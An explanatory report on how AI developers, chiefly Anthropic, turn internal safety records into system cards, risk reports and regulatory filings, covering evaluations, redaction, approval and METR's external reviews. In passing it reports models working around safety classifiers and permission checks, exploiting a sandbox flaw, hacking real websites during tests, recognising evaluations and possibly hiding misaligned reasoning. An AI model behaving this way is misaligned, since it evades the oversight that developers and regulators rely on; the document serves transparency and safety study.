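# Turning internal AI safety records into external safety reports, and what it costs

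## What are internal safety records and external safety reports?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour during training and after release. This work produces test scores, testers' notes, written risk assessments and files on things that went wrong. These, and any other documents or data that a developer keeps on a model's risks, are internal safety records. The developer uses them to prepare external safety reports for readers outside the company. Some are public, such as the long documents that accompany a new model, while others go to a regulator in confidence.

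Outsiders rarely see the records, so they depend on the reports. A customer choosing a model, a regulator checking compliance and a researcher comparing companies all work from information the developer has selected. Selecting that information takes effort, and publishing it carries risks for the developer.

### The internal records

An evaluation is a test with a fixed task and a scoring rule. Its log holds the model's answers, the scores and the settings of the run. Software writes most of the log, and its first readers are the engineers who built the test and the colleagues training the model. They run the same tests many times because the model keeps changing. OpenAI built automatic tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice partly to compare checkpoints (saved versions of a model during training), according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Anthropic's *System Card*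 (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the company also tests several checkpoints, then bases its judgment of risk on both the release candidate and the trend that led up to it.

Red-team notes come from people who attack the model to find its weaknesses. The testers may be employees or outside specialists, and they write for the teams that assess risks and build safeguards. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts in fields ranging from chemistry to law. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. The specialists then scored how much the model had contributed, from 0 to 4, and how feasible the scenario was, from 0 to 3. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable colleague, and a third gave it a 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2. The notes can themselves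 be hazardous, because a successful session may produce something close to a usable plan.

In a risk review, subject specialists pull this evidence together and argue for a conclusion about the level of danger. They write it for the executives who decide what to do with the model. Anthropic introduced two formal versions, the Capability Report and the Safeguards Report, in October 2024 to give its decision makers a fuller picture, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some reviews take place well before any release. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment, meaning use of a model inside the company that built it.

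Incident files document harmful or unexpected events for the people who must respond to them. Monitoring software, security staff, outside testers and ordinary employees all contribute. While Anthropic's staff were using Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An outside testing partner also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. Other files begin with a complaint from staff, who at Anthropic can report suspected breaches of the company's safety policy, anonymously if they wish. Anthropic promises to investigate each report, document the findings and update its board every quarter.

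Decision memos record who approved the training, internal use or release of a model, and on what evidence. Senior managers write them for the board and for anyone who later needs to reconstruct the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and share their decisions with the board.

A few records exist because a company has promised the public an answer. Anthropic aimed to develop an internal red-teaming method at least as good as its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past its safeguards. It planned to test this by comparing the two sets of findings in a report. Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* in October 2026 that it had met the goal, after comparing the method with bounties it ran between April and September.

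### The external reports

Developers publish a system card when they release a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card, and even a single company can use both terms. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records a change from "model card" to "system card", but an entry four days later refers to "the Opus 4.5 model card".

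Anthropic's Risk Report covers all the company's in-scope models together and appears every three to six months, whether or not a release is due. It can therefore include models that stay inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than its Mythos models and that it did not plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). System cards accompany releases, so an outsider who read only those could miss such a model.

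A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing severe risks and responding when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the company issued five versions of it between February and July 2026. Anthropic maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy such a model. The European counterpart, the Model Report, is confidential. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send it to the EU AI Office, which supervises these models. An incident report notifies an authority of a serious event. California gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or twenty-four hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to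 Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*.

The table lists each report with its readers, timing and source material. The last column is partly inferred from what each report has to contain.

| Report | Main readers | Timing | Internal records it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Public: customers, researchers, press | With each model release | Evaluation logs, red-team notes, monitoring results, some incident files |
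| Risk Report (Anthropic) | Public, in a redacted version; staff and external reviewers, in fuller ones | Every three to six months | Risk reviews, evaluation logs, monitoring results, incident files, past deployment decisions |
| Safety framework | Public and regulators | Standing document; SB 53 requires a yearly review | Risk reviews, decision memos, lessons from earlier assessments |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | Public | When a developer deploys a new or modified frontier model | Risk reviews, evaluation logs |
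| Model Report (EU Code) | EU AI Office, in confidence | When a model goes on the EU market | Evaluation logs, red-team notes, risk reviews, records of internal use |
| Incident report | Authorities, such as California's Office of Emergency Services | Within days or hours of the event | Incident files, monitoring logs |

Some documents have both internal and external versions. Anthropic shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version with the rest of its regular-clearance staff. The company removes more passages from the public version.

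### Why a record cannot simply become a report

Internal records are provisional and written for readers who know how the company tests. For example, Anthropic recently updated its software for running the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice exam that includes images. With the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, but an outsider who read the logs without knowing about the update could easily conclude that Mythos 5 had overtaken Opus 5.

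Test results also depend on the version of the model. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier checkpoint without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. Similarly, much of OpenAI's 2023 discussion of GPT-4's risks concerned an early version with few protections, and the public version behaved more safely in most cases. Colleagues on the project would have known which version a result came from, but a result is close to useless to an outsider unless the report states the version, the scoring rule and the threshold.

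Records also contain secrets. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) examine what developers risk by describing the models they use in-house. Details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy or alert rivals to a new training run long before release. Details of safeguards could help an attacker, and possibly a misaligned model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. They concede that this will not fully protect a company whose internal practices would look bad to anyone. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic withheld one appendix entirely, including its title. Two months later, it cited misuse risk and commercial sensitivity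 as its reasons for cutting text from a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

Outsiders can also hold a published report against the company that wrote it. Charnock and colleagues count this as a benefit, since disclosure gives outsiders a record against which to check later claims and conduct. Small errors therefore matter to the developer. After releasing the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic corrected one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. It also narrowed a commitment about "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models", to match the promise in an earlier card. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described the alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low" where the body of the card had "very low". An engineer can fix a slip like that in a working note without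 telling anyone, but readers may already have quoted it from a public card.

### From two pages to two hundred

The system card descends from a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model should come with a record of one or two pages. The proposal was concerned more with uneven performance than with catastrophe. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no document that would have warned them. A model card would therefore state a model's intended uses and break down its test results by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The paper gave two examples, one for a smile detector and one for a classifier of toxic comments. The proposal already allowed companies to keep proprietary training techniques secret.

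OpenAI adapted the idea to products built around a model. It published a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* of 2023 links to that card. The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well as the model itself. The risks it listed ranged from hallucination to weapons proliferation. OpenAI warned that the card was not comprehensive and that the company had picked the examples to illustrate particular concerns.

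The documents then grew quickly. The dave.engineer blog post *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) lists Anthropic's November 2025 card at 150 pages, and the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Much of the added length covers subjects outside the original template. Nearly 50 pages of the September card deal with alignment, and more than 25 with the model's possible welfare. The August 2026 Risk Report is a separate document of 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

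This growth comes from a few large developers. Across the wider field, many model cards still contain little detail. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating model cards automatically, cites a 2024 analysis in which Liang and colleagues examined a large number of cards and found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

For most of this period, reporting was voluntary. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and still describes the policy as voluntary. In the EU, the AI Act has placed documentation duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and signing the Code of Practice is one way to meet them. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A large developer in 2026 therefore writes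 some reports because the law requires them and others because it promised to, often from the same underlying records.

### Four costs

The first burden of reporting is staff time, because the specialists who can explain a test are often the ones who should be running the next one. Anthropic's early policy called for a comprehensive reassessment after three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In 2024 the company extended that to six months. It found that the shorter cycle had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thoroughness and better methods.

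Developers spend money on computing power, outside experts and human comparison groups for safety tests. For one test of biological design skill, Anthropic relied on a partner firm that had given 57 skilled people the same challenge since 2018. The company may skip its most labor-intensive studies for a model that does not advance the frontier.

A company can face legal action over what it publishes and what it fails to publish. According to Brookings, each violation of SB 53 can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A plaintiff may also quote a company's own report in court. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in November, in *AISN #86*, that AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control of their systems.

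The last drawback is that competitors could learn from a report how a company trains its models, or attackers could learn where its safeguards are weak. A developer can reduce this risk by cutting more from the public version, but each cut leaves readers with less evidence for judging whether the conclusion is sound.

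## How does an internal record become a published report?

A developer gathers test results from its internal records, reconciles those from different checkpoints, and chooses which ones to report. Staff then write up the findings, redact sensitive passages, and send the text to executives for approval. Staff may have to correct the report after publication.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, describes how the company drafts, approves and distributes a Risk Report. The policy has no equivalent procedure for system cards. It also has no rules for reconciling checkpoints or correcting a published error, so the evidence on those steps comes from individual reports and from outsiders who have examined them.

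In this invented example, a developer tests whether its new model can find mistakes in written instructions for laboratory experiments. The test has 200 questions, and software grades the answers. Any model that averages above 70% with its safeguards off goes to a panel of specialists for closer study.

### Gathering the results

At Anthropic, the specialists who assess the risks also draft the report. For every model in scope, they collect the results of capability and alignment tests, including relevant tests by outside parties, and describe the safeguards in place. For the period since the previous Risk Report, they also have to report where safeguards lapsed or changed, how the company decided to start using new models internally, and which of its published safety goals it missed. Test logs contain little of this, so the drafters presumably depend on colleagues in security, monitoring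 and product teams.

A Risk Report covers evidence up to a coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this rule in July 2026 so that drafters would not have to add the company's latest changes at short notice. It wants Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months. Drafters may include later information, but Anthropic does not promise that it will be complete. A report published on 14 August used the full 30 days, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

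Anthropic (2025) had already used a cut-off of this kind for a pilot report. The company relied largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025, the day it finished the main draft for reviewers, and made further edits after receiving their comments.

Drafters can only report what somebody has found. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. According to thezvi, the company noticed them only because events at OpenAI had prompted the search. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered its questions. Casar wanted to know which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell how much of the company's testing the search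 covered.

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, posted on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best performance. These included sampling several answers and keeping the best, and prompting the model to reason before it answered. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had badly underestimated its models. Its internal Capability Report noted the omission, so a published report that copied the scores without the note would have left out the main reason to doubt them.

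In the invented example, the developer runs its test three times on an earlier checkpoint and three times on the version it plans to release, all with safeguards off. It then runs the test three more times on the release version with safeguards on. An engineer reading the answers marked wrong finds that the grading software rejected correct volumes given in microlitres because the answer key used millilitres. She regrades all nine runs.

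| Version tested (invented) | Safeguards | Correct answers out of 200, by run | Average before regrading | Average after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Off | 124, 130, 127 | 63.5% | 66.5% |
| Release version | Off | 134, 140, 137 | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| Release version | On | 14, 18, 16 | 8% | 8% |

If the fault had gone unnoticed, the release version's score would have stayed at 68.5%, under the company's 70% threshold, and the panel would never have looked at it. The final report will probably give only the regraded average, leaving out the fault, the original scores and the spread between runs.

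### Reconciling the checkpoints

The engineers who ran the tests are best placed to decide which results are comparable. If the invented developer had regraded only the release version, its lead over the earlier checkpoint would have appeared to be nine percentage points instead of the true six. A drafter working from a spreadsheet of averages could not have spotted the mistake.

Anthropic's policy requires evidence on each model in scope and lets drafters analyse similar models together if they justify the grouping. It does not specify which checkpoint's results should represent a model. This became an issue in November 2026, when the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside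 organizations tested that model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do.

thezvi pointed out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version of the model, which was better at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. METR's findings on AI research and development may therefore overstate the released model's abilities. A few days before the release, METR had also estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate concerned yet another model, called Model 4 in METR's report and "internal model" in the system card. Readers combining the two documents have to work out which names refer to the same model.

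The invented developer takes the simplest course and reports only the release version's score. Readers get the right score for the product they can buy, but the report leaves out the six-point rise between checkpoints, which would have helped them guess how the next model might perform.

### Results before and after safeguards

A model may know a lot about chemical weapons but refuse to discuss them. Testers switch off its safeguards to measure what it knows, and switch them on to measure how much of that knowledge a user can obtain. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argued that developers should publish both results. Scores without safeguards indicate how much harm could result if an attacker broke through them or stole the model. Scores with safeguards indicate whether they work, provided that the testers seriously tried to defeat them.

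The researchers demonstrated the difference on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests a would-be weapon maker might send. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models each complied with fewer than 15%.

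A report with only the knowledge scores would have made o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying, and one with only the compliance rates would have shown no difference between o1 and Gemini. Bowen and colleagues chose their danger thresholds arbitrarily, at 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and did not present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation. The argument for publishing both numbers does not depend on where the thresholds are set.

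Developers differed in what they reported at that time. Bowen and colleagues credited OpenAI with publishing results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Google's card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards on and gave limited detail on method. Meta stated that it had not detected meaningful help for malicious actors from its largest Llama 3.1 model, a statement the researchers found vague. Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards on. Among Chinese developers, Alibaba published basic results with safeguards for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. These models are old, so the comparison is evidence of how much practice varied in the past but doesn't establish what each company does today.

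In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but its safeguards block high-risk tasks such as writing exploits and send those requests to the older Opus 4.8. A Fable customer could therefore get much less help with an attack than the Mythos score suggests.

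Help Net Security reported that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and described the new safeguards as equally robust. The number of blocks is useful to customers tired of refusals, but readers would need to know how often attackers got past each version's safeguards to check the claim about robustness.

The invented developer faces the same choice. The release version scores 72.5% with safeguards off and 8% with them on. The developer's red team then rewords the questions to disguise their purpose and gets correct answers to 62 of the 200, or 31%. All three figures are accurate, but the report's opening summary has room for only one. Although 8% would make the model look safer, the drafters pick 72.5% because the panel's 70% line applies to the model without safeguards.

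### Writing claims that a stranger can check

The drafters now have to explain to people who have never seen the test what it measured and what result would have changed the company's conclusion. The Mythos 5.2 system card describes a test in which teams of experts used the model to work on a biological scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but they gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic published both results, though the time estimate alone would have been more alarming and the feasibility scores alone more reassuring. It concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel biological weapons.

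thezvi agreed with the conclusion but objected that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have reversed it. Anthropic has partly conceded the point. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its research thresholds required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had stopped naming decisive tests in advance in October 2024, because its most accurate tests changed too often and fixed ones might miss new risks. Drafters must instead argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. This lets them use better evidence as it becomes available, but an outsider has no fixed score against which to check the decision.

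Even a threshold with a number in it can be hard to word clearly. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if the company sees or expects progress at double the normal rate, and if automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. Anthropic clarified its wording in April 2026 because readers could have taken the original to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. It revised the definition again in July and acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice.

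Anthropic addressed this threshold in the Mythos 5.2 card, stating its belief that using the model internally did not double the pace of its research. It also published an estimate of 1.88 times the normal rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When it refitted its statistical model 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher. thezvi used these figures to argue that the company could not confidently rule out a doubling. His objection is fair on the numbers alone, and he could make it only because Anthropic had published the uncertainty along with the estimate.

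A day after the release, Anthropic updated the filing for its planned stock-market listing to disclose that it had determined the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible, since the card was about the current model's effect and the filing also covered later models. Still, someone who read only the card would have got a more reassuring picture.

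A single percentage can also mislead when it is reported without the test conditions. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Most of the scenarios had no solution that stayed inside the sandbox, so neither percentage estimates how often the model would break out in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Part of the improvement could come from the model recognizing that it was being tested, so a drafter who quoted 3.1% without this caveat would be overstating the result.

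Experts can struggle with a finished report too. When METR reviewed one section of the February 2026 Risk Report, it sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions about specific passages, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It had these questions even though its reviewers already had text that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Ordinary readers have no one to ask, so the drafters have to answer such questions in the report itself.

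In the invented example, the drafters write: "With safeguards off, the release version answered 72.5% of 200 questions correctly, averaged over three runs, which is above our 70% threshold for specialist review. With safeguards on, it answered 8% correctly, or 31% when testers disguised the questions." This passage is much longer than the number in the summary, but it still leaves out the earlier checkpoint and the grading fault.

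### Redacting for different readers

Anthropic prepares complete and lightly redacted versions of its Risk Reports for staff, as well as a public version. It may cut passages from the public version for reasons such as legal compliance, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. When it commissions a full external review, it withholds from the reviewers only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

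Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to sharing the complete report with everyone who had regular clearance. Anthropic changed this because some information was both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. But employees who see the full report can object if they think the public version is misleading, and a smaller group may include fewer people who know enough to notice.

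The policy commits Anthropic to disclosing every redaction in the public version and trying to give a brief reason, although the company warns that many reasons will be very general. The policy does not name the person who decides on each redaction. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave the redacted passages to METR and to its own Stress-Testing Team, an internal group that reviewed the draft, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

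Security staff at the invented company worry that publishing the 31% figure would show attackers that disguising a question often works. They replace the last clause with a note, "One result redacted to reduce misuse risk," so the public version gives 8% as the only score with safeguards on. Readers can see from the note that a result was cut, but not that the missing figure is almost four times as high. The redaction is material because the higher figure could change a reader's view of how well the safeguards work.

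### Getting approval

Before a Risk Report reaches the executives, Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders as well. Drafters may use the criticism to improve the text, but they do not have to resolve every objection. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for the company's plans. Afterwards, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the board's members, receive the report, the decision and the internal comments, including any dissent.

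The public has no such guarantee, because the policy does not require Anthropic to publish its colleagues' criticism. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic did publish a review that its own model, Claude, wrote of its misalignment assessment. According to thezvi, one concern in the review was that a company tends to manage whatever it knows it will measure, which would make good results on its alignment tests less reassuring.

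In most cases the board and the trust learn of the decision but don't have to approve it. They must explicitly approve it when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The trust can also request an external review of any report, but it had not done so for the August report.

This arrangement gives the Responsible Scaling Officer a great deal of power. The officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, approves decisions on developing and deploying models, and signs off on the report that justifies those decisions. The board must approve changes to the policy, and about once a year Anthropic commissions an outside party to check that it followed the main procedures. That check does not assess whether the conclusions were right, so an executive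 who followed every step but accepted a weak argument would pass.

### Publishing and correcting

A report does not always appear with the model it describes. Anthropic announced that it would publish its report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 shortly after the model's launch, and released what it called the "external-facing version" on 10 February 2026. Under the current policy, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

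Outside criticism can lead to changes after that, and the public text may be slow to catch up. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report, then a revision that Anthropic sent it on 3 March. When METR published both reviews on 12 March, it still expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the revision. METR (2026) described the same situation in May, after examining two versions of a section of the February Risk Report. For a time, people could read METR's review of a text they could not yet see. To help, METR added an appendix on how its two reviews differed.

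A review may also be out of date by the time it appears. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the August report, and covered the models as they were on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

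Some problems and changes become public only in the next report. Anthropic's policy allows it to change the safeguards it has described if it tracks noteworthy changes and reports them, generally in a later Risk Report. In August 2026, the company disclosed that its filters against biological weapons work had not run on a large body of contractor chats for eleven months. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million and dated the gap from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had published its February Risk Report during that gap. The August report also raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

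The invented developer was lucky that its engineer found the grading fault before publication. If the engineer had found it a month after publication, the developer would already have reported a score of 68.5% and said that the model did not need specialist review. Correcting the score by four percentage points would then have reversed that decision when customers already had the model.

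## What is left out, and can outside reviewers tell whether it matters?

Developers mark some of the places where they remove text from a safety report, but readers can't see the gaps that are left unmarked. Anthropic has written rules for marked redactions, and METR has compared several of the company's reports with fuller versions. METR found little to object to in the marked redactions, but it learned of some more troubling gaps only by asking follow-up questions.

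### The grounds for redaction

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives four reasons for cutting text from the public version of a Risk Report. The company may be legally required to withhold it, for example by export controls, national security rules or a contract with another firm. It may want to protect intellectual property, including technical details of its models, its training methods and other confidential business information. It may think publication would help someone cause harm, or it may need to protect a person's privacy. The policy allows other reasons too, although Anthropic says it aims to minimize redactions.

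A developer could stretch "intellectual property" to cover much of an internal safety record by describing it as confidential business information. Anthropic has sometimes stated a narrower standard. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it cut commercially sensitive text only where the public benefit did not justify revealing it. Under that standard, the company still decides whether the benefit to other people justifies the harm to its own business.

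Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an early example of a labelled redacted version. It argued that the company's protections against weapons-related misuse met the company's own standard. Anthropic said in a notice at the front that a fuller internal version existed and that it had withheld proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses that staff were still refining. Unfinished analysis is not among the four reasons for withholding material in the current policy. The notice did not give the number or location of the cuts, so readers could not use it to judge whether a particular section was complete.

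The public version still contained useful evidence, including an encouraging result and a good reason to discount it. Anthropic had challenged people to get past its classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous requests, and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. But Anthropic warned that these were earlier classifiers and that the ones in its products were smaller and might be less robust.

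### When a redacted report needs an outside reviewer

Anthropic calls a Risk Report "significantly redacted" when the cuts remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. The cuts must leave someone who has only the public version unable to meaningfully decide whether to agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

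Anthropic's rule requires an external review of a significantly redacted report only if the report also covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. Suppose the invented developer in the previous section were subject to this rule. It cut the 31% score that its model achieved when testers disguised their questions, and left in the reassuring 8%. Readers could not have judged the safeguards from that version, so the report would probably count as significantly redacted. The rule would still not require an outside reviewer, because the model's danger came from its knowledge of laboratory work, and the model had not automated AI research.

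The requirement also depends on a threshold that Anthropic can change, and did change twice in 2026. Writing about the August report, thezvi predicted that if a frontier developer's model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. But in November Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing that it had determined the threshold was met. External review may therefore be compulsory for its next Risk Report if the cuts are significant. This is open to dispute because the policy refers to a model that has crossed the threshold, while the determination relied partly on future models.

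The trust can request an external review of a whole report or of single sections, and the review can be public or private. It requested none for the August report, and thezvi thought it should at least request one next time. METR's reviews up to May 2026 seem to have gone beyond what the policy required, since Anthropic had not by then concluded that any of its models crossed the threshold.

In a full external review, Anthropic has to send the report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. It asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer judges the evidence and the reasoning, then considers what the redactions cover, whether the stated reasons for them are sound, whether they balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether they bear on any disagreement between reviewer and company.

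### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic first tried this with a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes more than two months of work, from the first draft on 20 August to the last on 26 October. METR saw the report with and without redactions. It also read a draft review by Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team, samples of alignment test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how autonomously Opus 4 could work.

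METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist of statements that had to be true for the safety argument to hold. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. The statements included that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that the model had never been seen deliberately underperforming on a test. The list ended with broader statements, including one that Anthropic had shared everything else it knew that researchers would consider essential for estimating the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

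To check the answers, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could also approach staff privately. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it wrote the review. That employee's account was not substantially inconsistent with the company's answers, but one person can know only part of what happens in a large company. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to make them available to its staff, who might notice a mistake.

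Anthropic changed one answer about its training after METR asked for more detail. The company monitors the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of this training pressure was negligible. After METR's question, the company investigated, found evidence that the amount "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of the report.

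The finding weakened an answer METR had expected to rely on, and comparing the redacted and complete reports would not have exposed it. Anthropic's own staff had to investigate before they could correct the answer. Anthropic later published information about training pressure on the chain of thought in its system card for a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

METR's criticisms also led to other changes. An earlier version of its review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the final version listed 9 and 3. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were gone. METR calls an issue significant if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the report's main conclusion.

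Three significant issues remained, two of them about whether Opus 4 could hide misaligned goals. METR thought the model might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and might recognize a test without mentioning it. Either possibility would make good test results less reassuring. The third issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of some forms of sabotage. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

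The redactions were small and marked in place. They covered how Anthropic filtered its training data and trained its models, how its models differed across generations, and the status of its internal research. METR considered two of them material to its assessment. One hid estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4 over an earlier model, and the other hid details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought it was right to withhold both but asked Anthropic to summarize what the cuts contained. The final public version includes a statement that Anthropic had given METR this information. METR could confirm that it had seen the computing estimates but could not vouch for their accuracy, because it had no direct way to check them.

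### Five redactions and some unmarked facts

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) made a similar argument for a newer model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined all five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Anthropic cited intellectual property as the reason for four of the cuts and public safety for the fifth.

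METR had small objections to the labels on the five redactions. One of the four "intellectual property" passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. The public safety redaction also protected Anthropic's operational security, and METR would have preferred a label that included this. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

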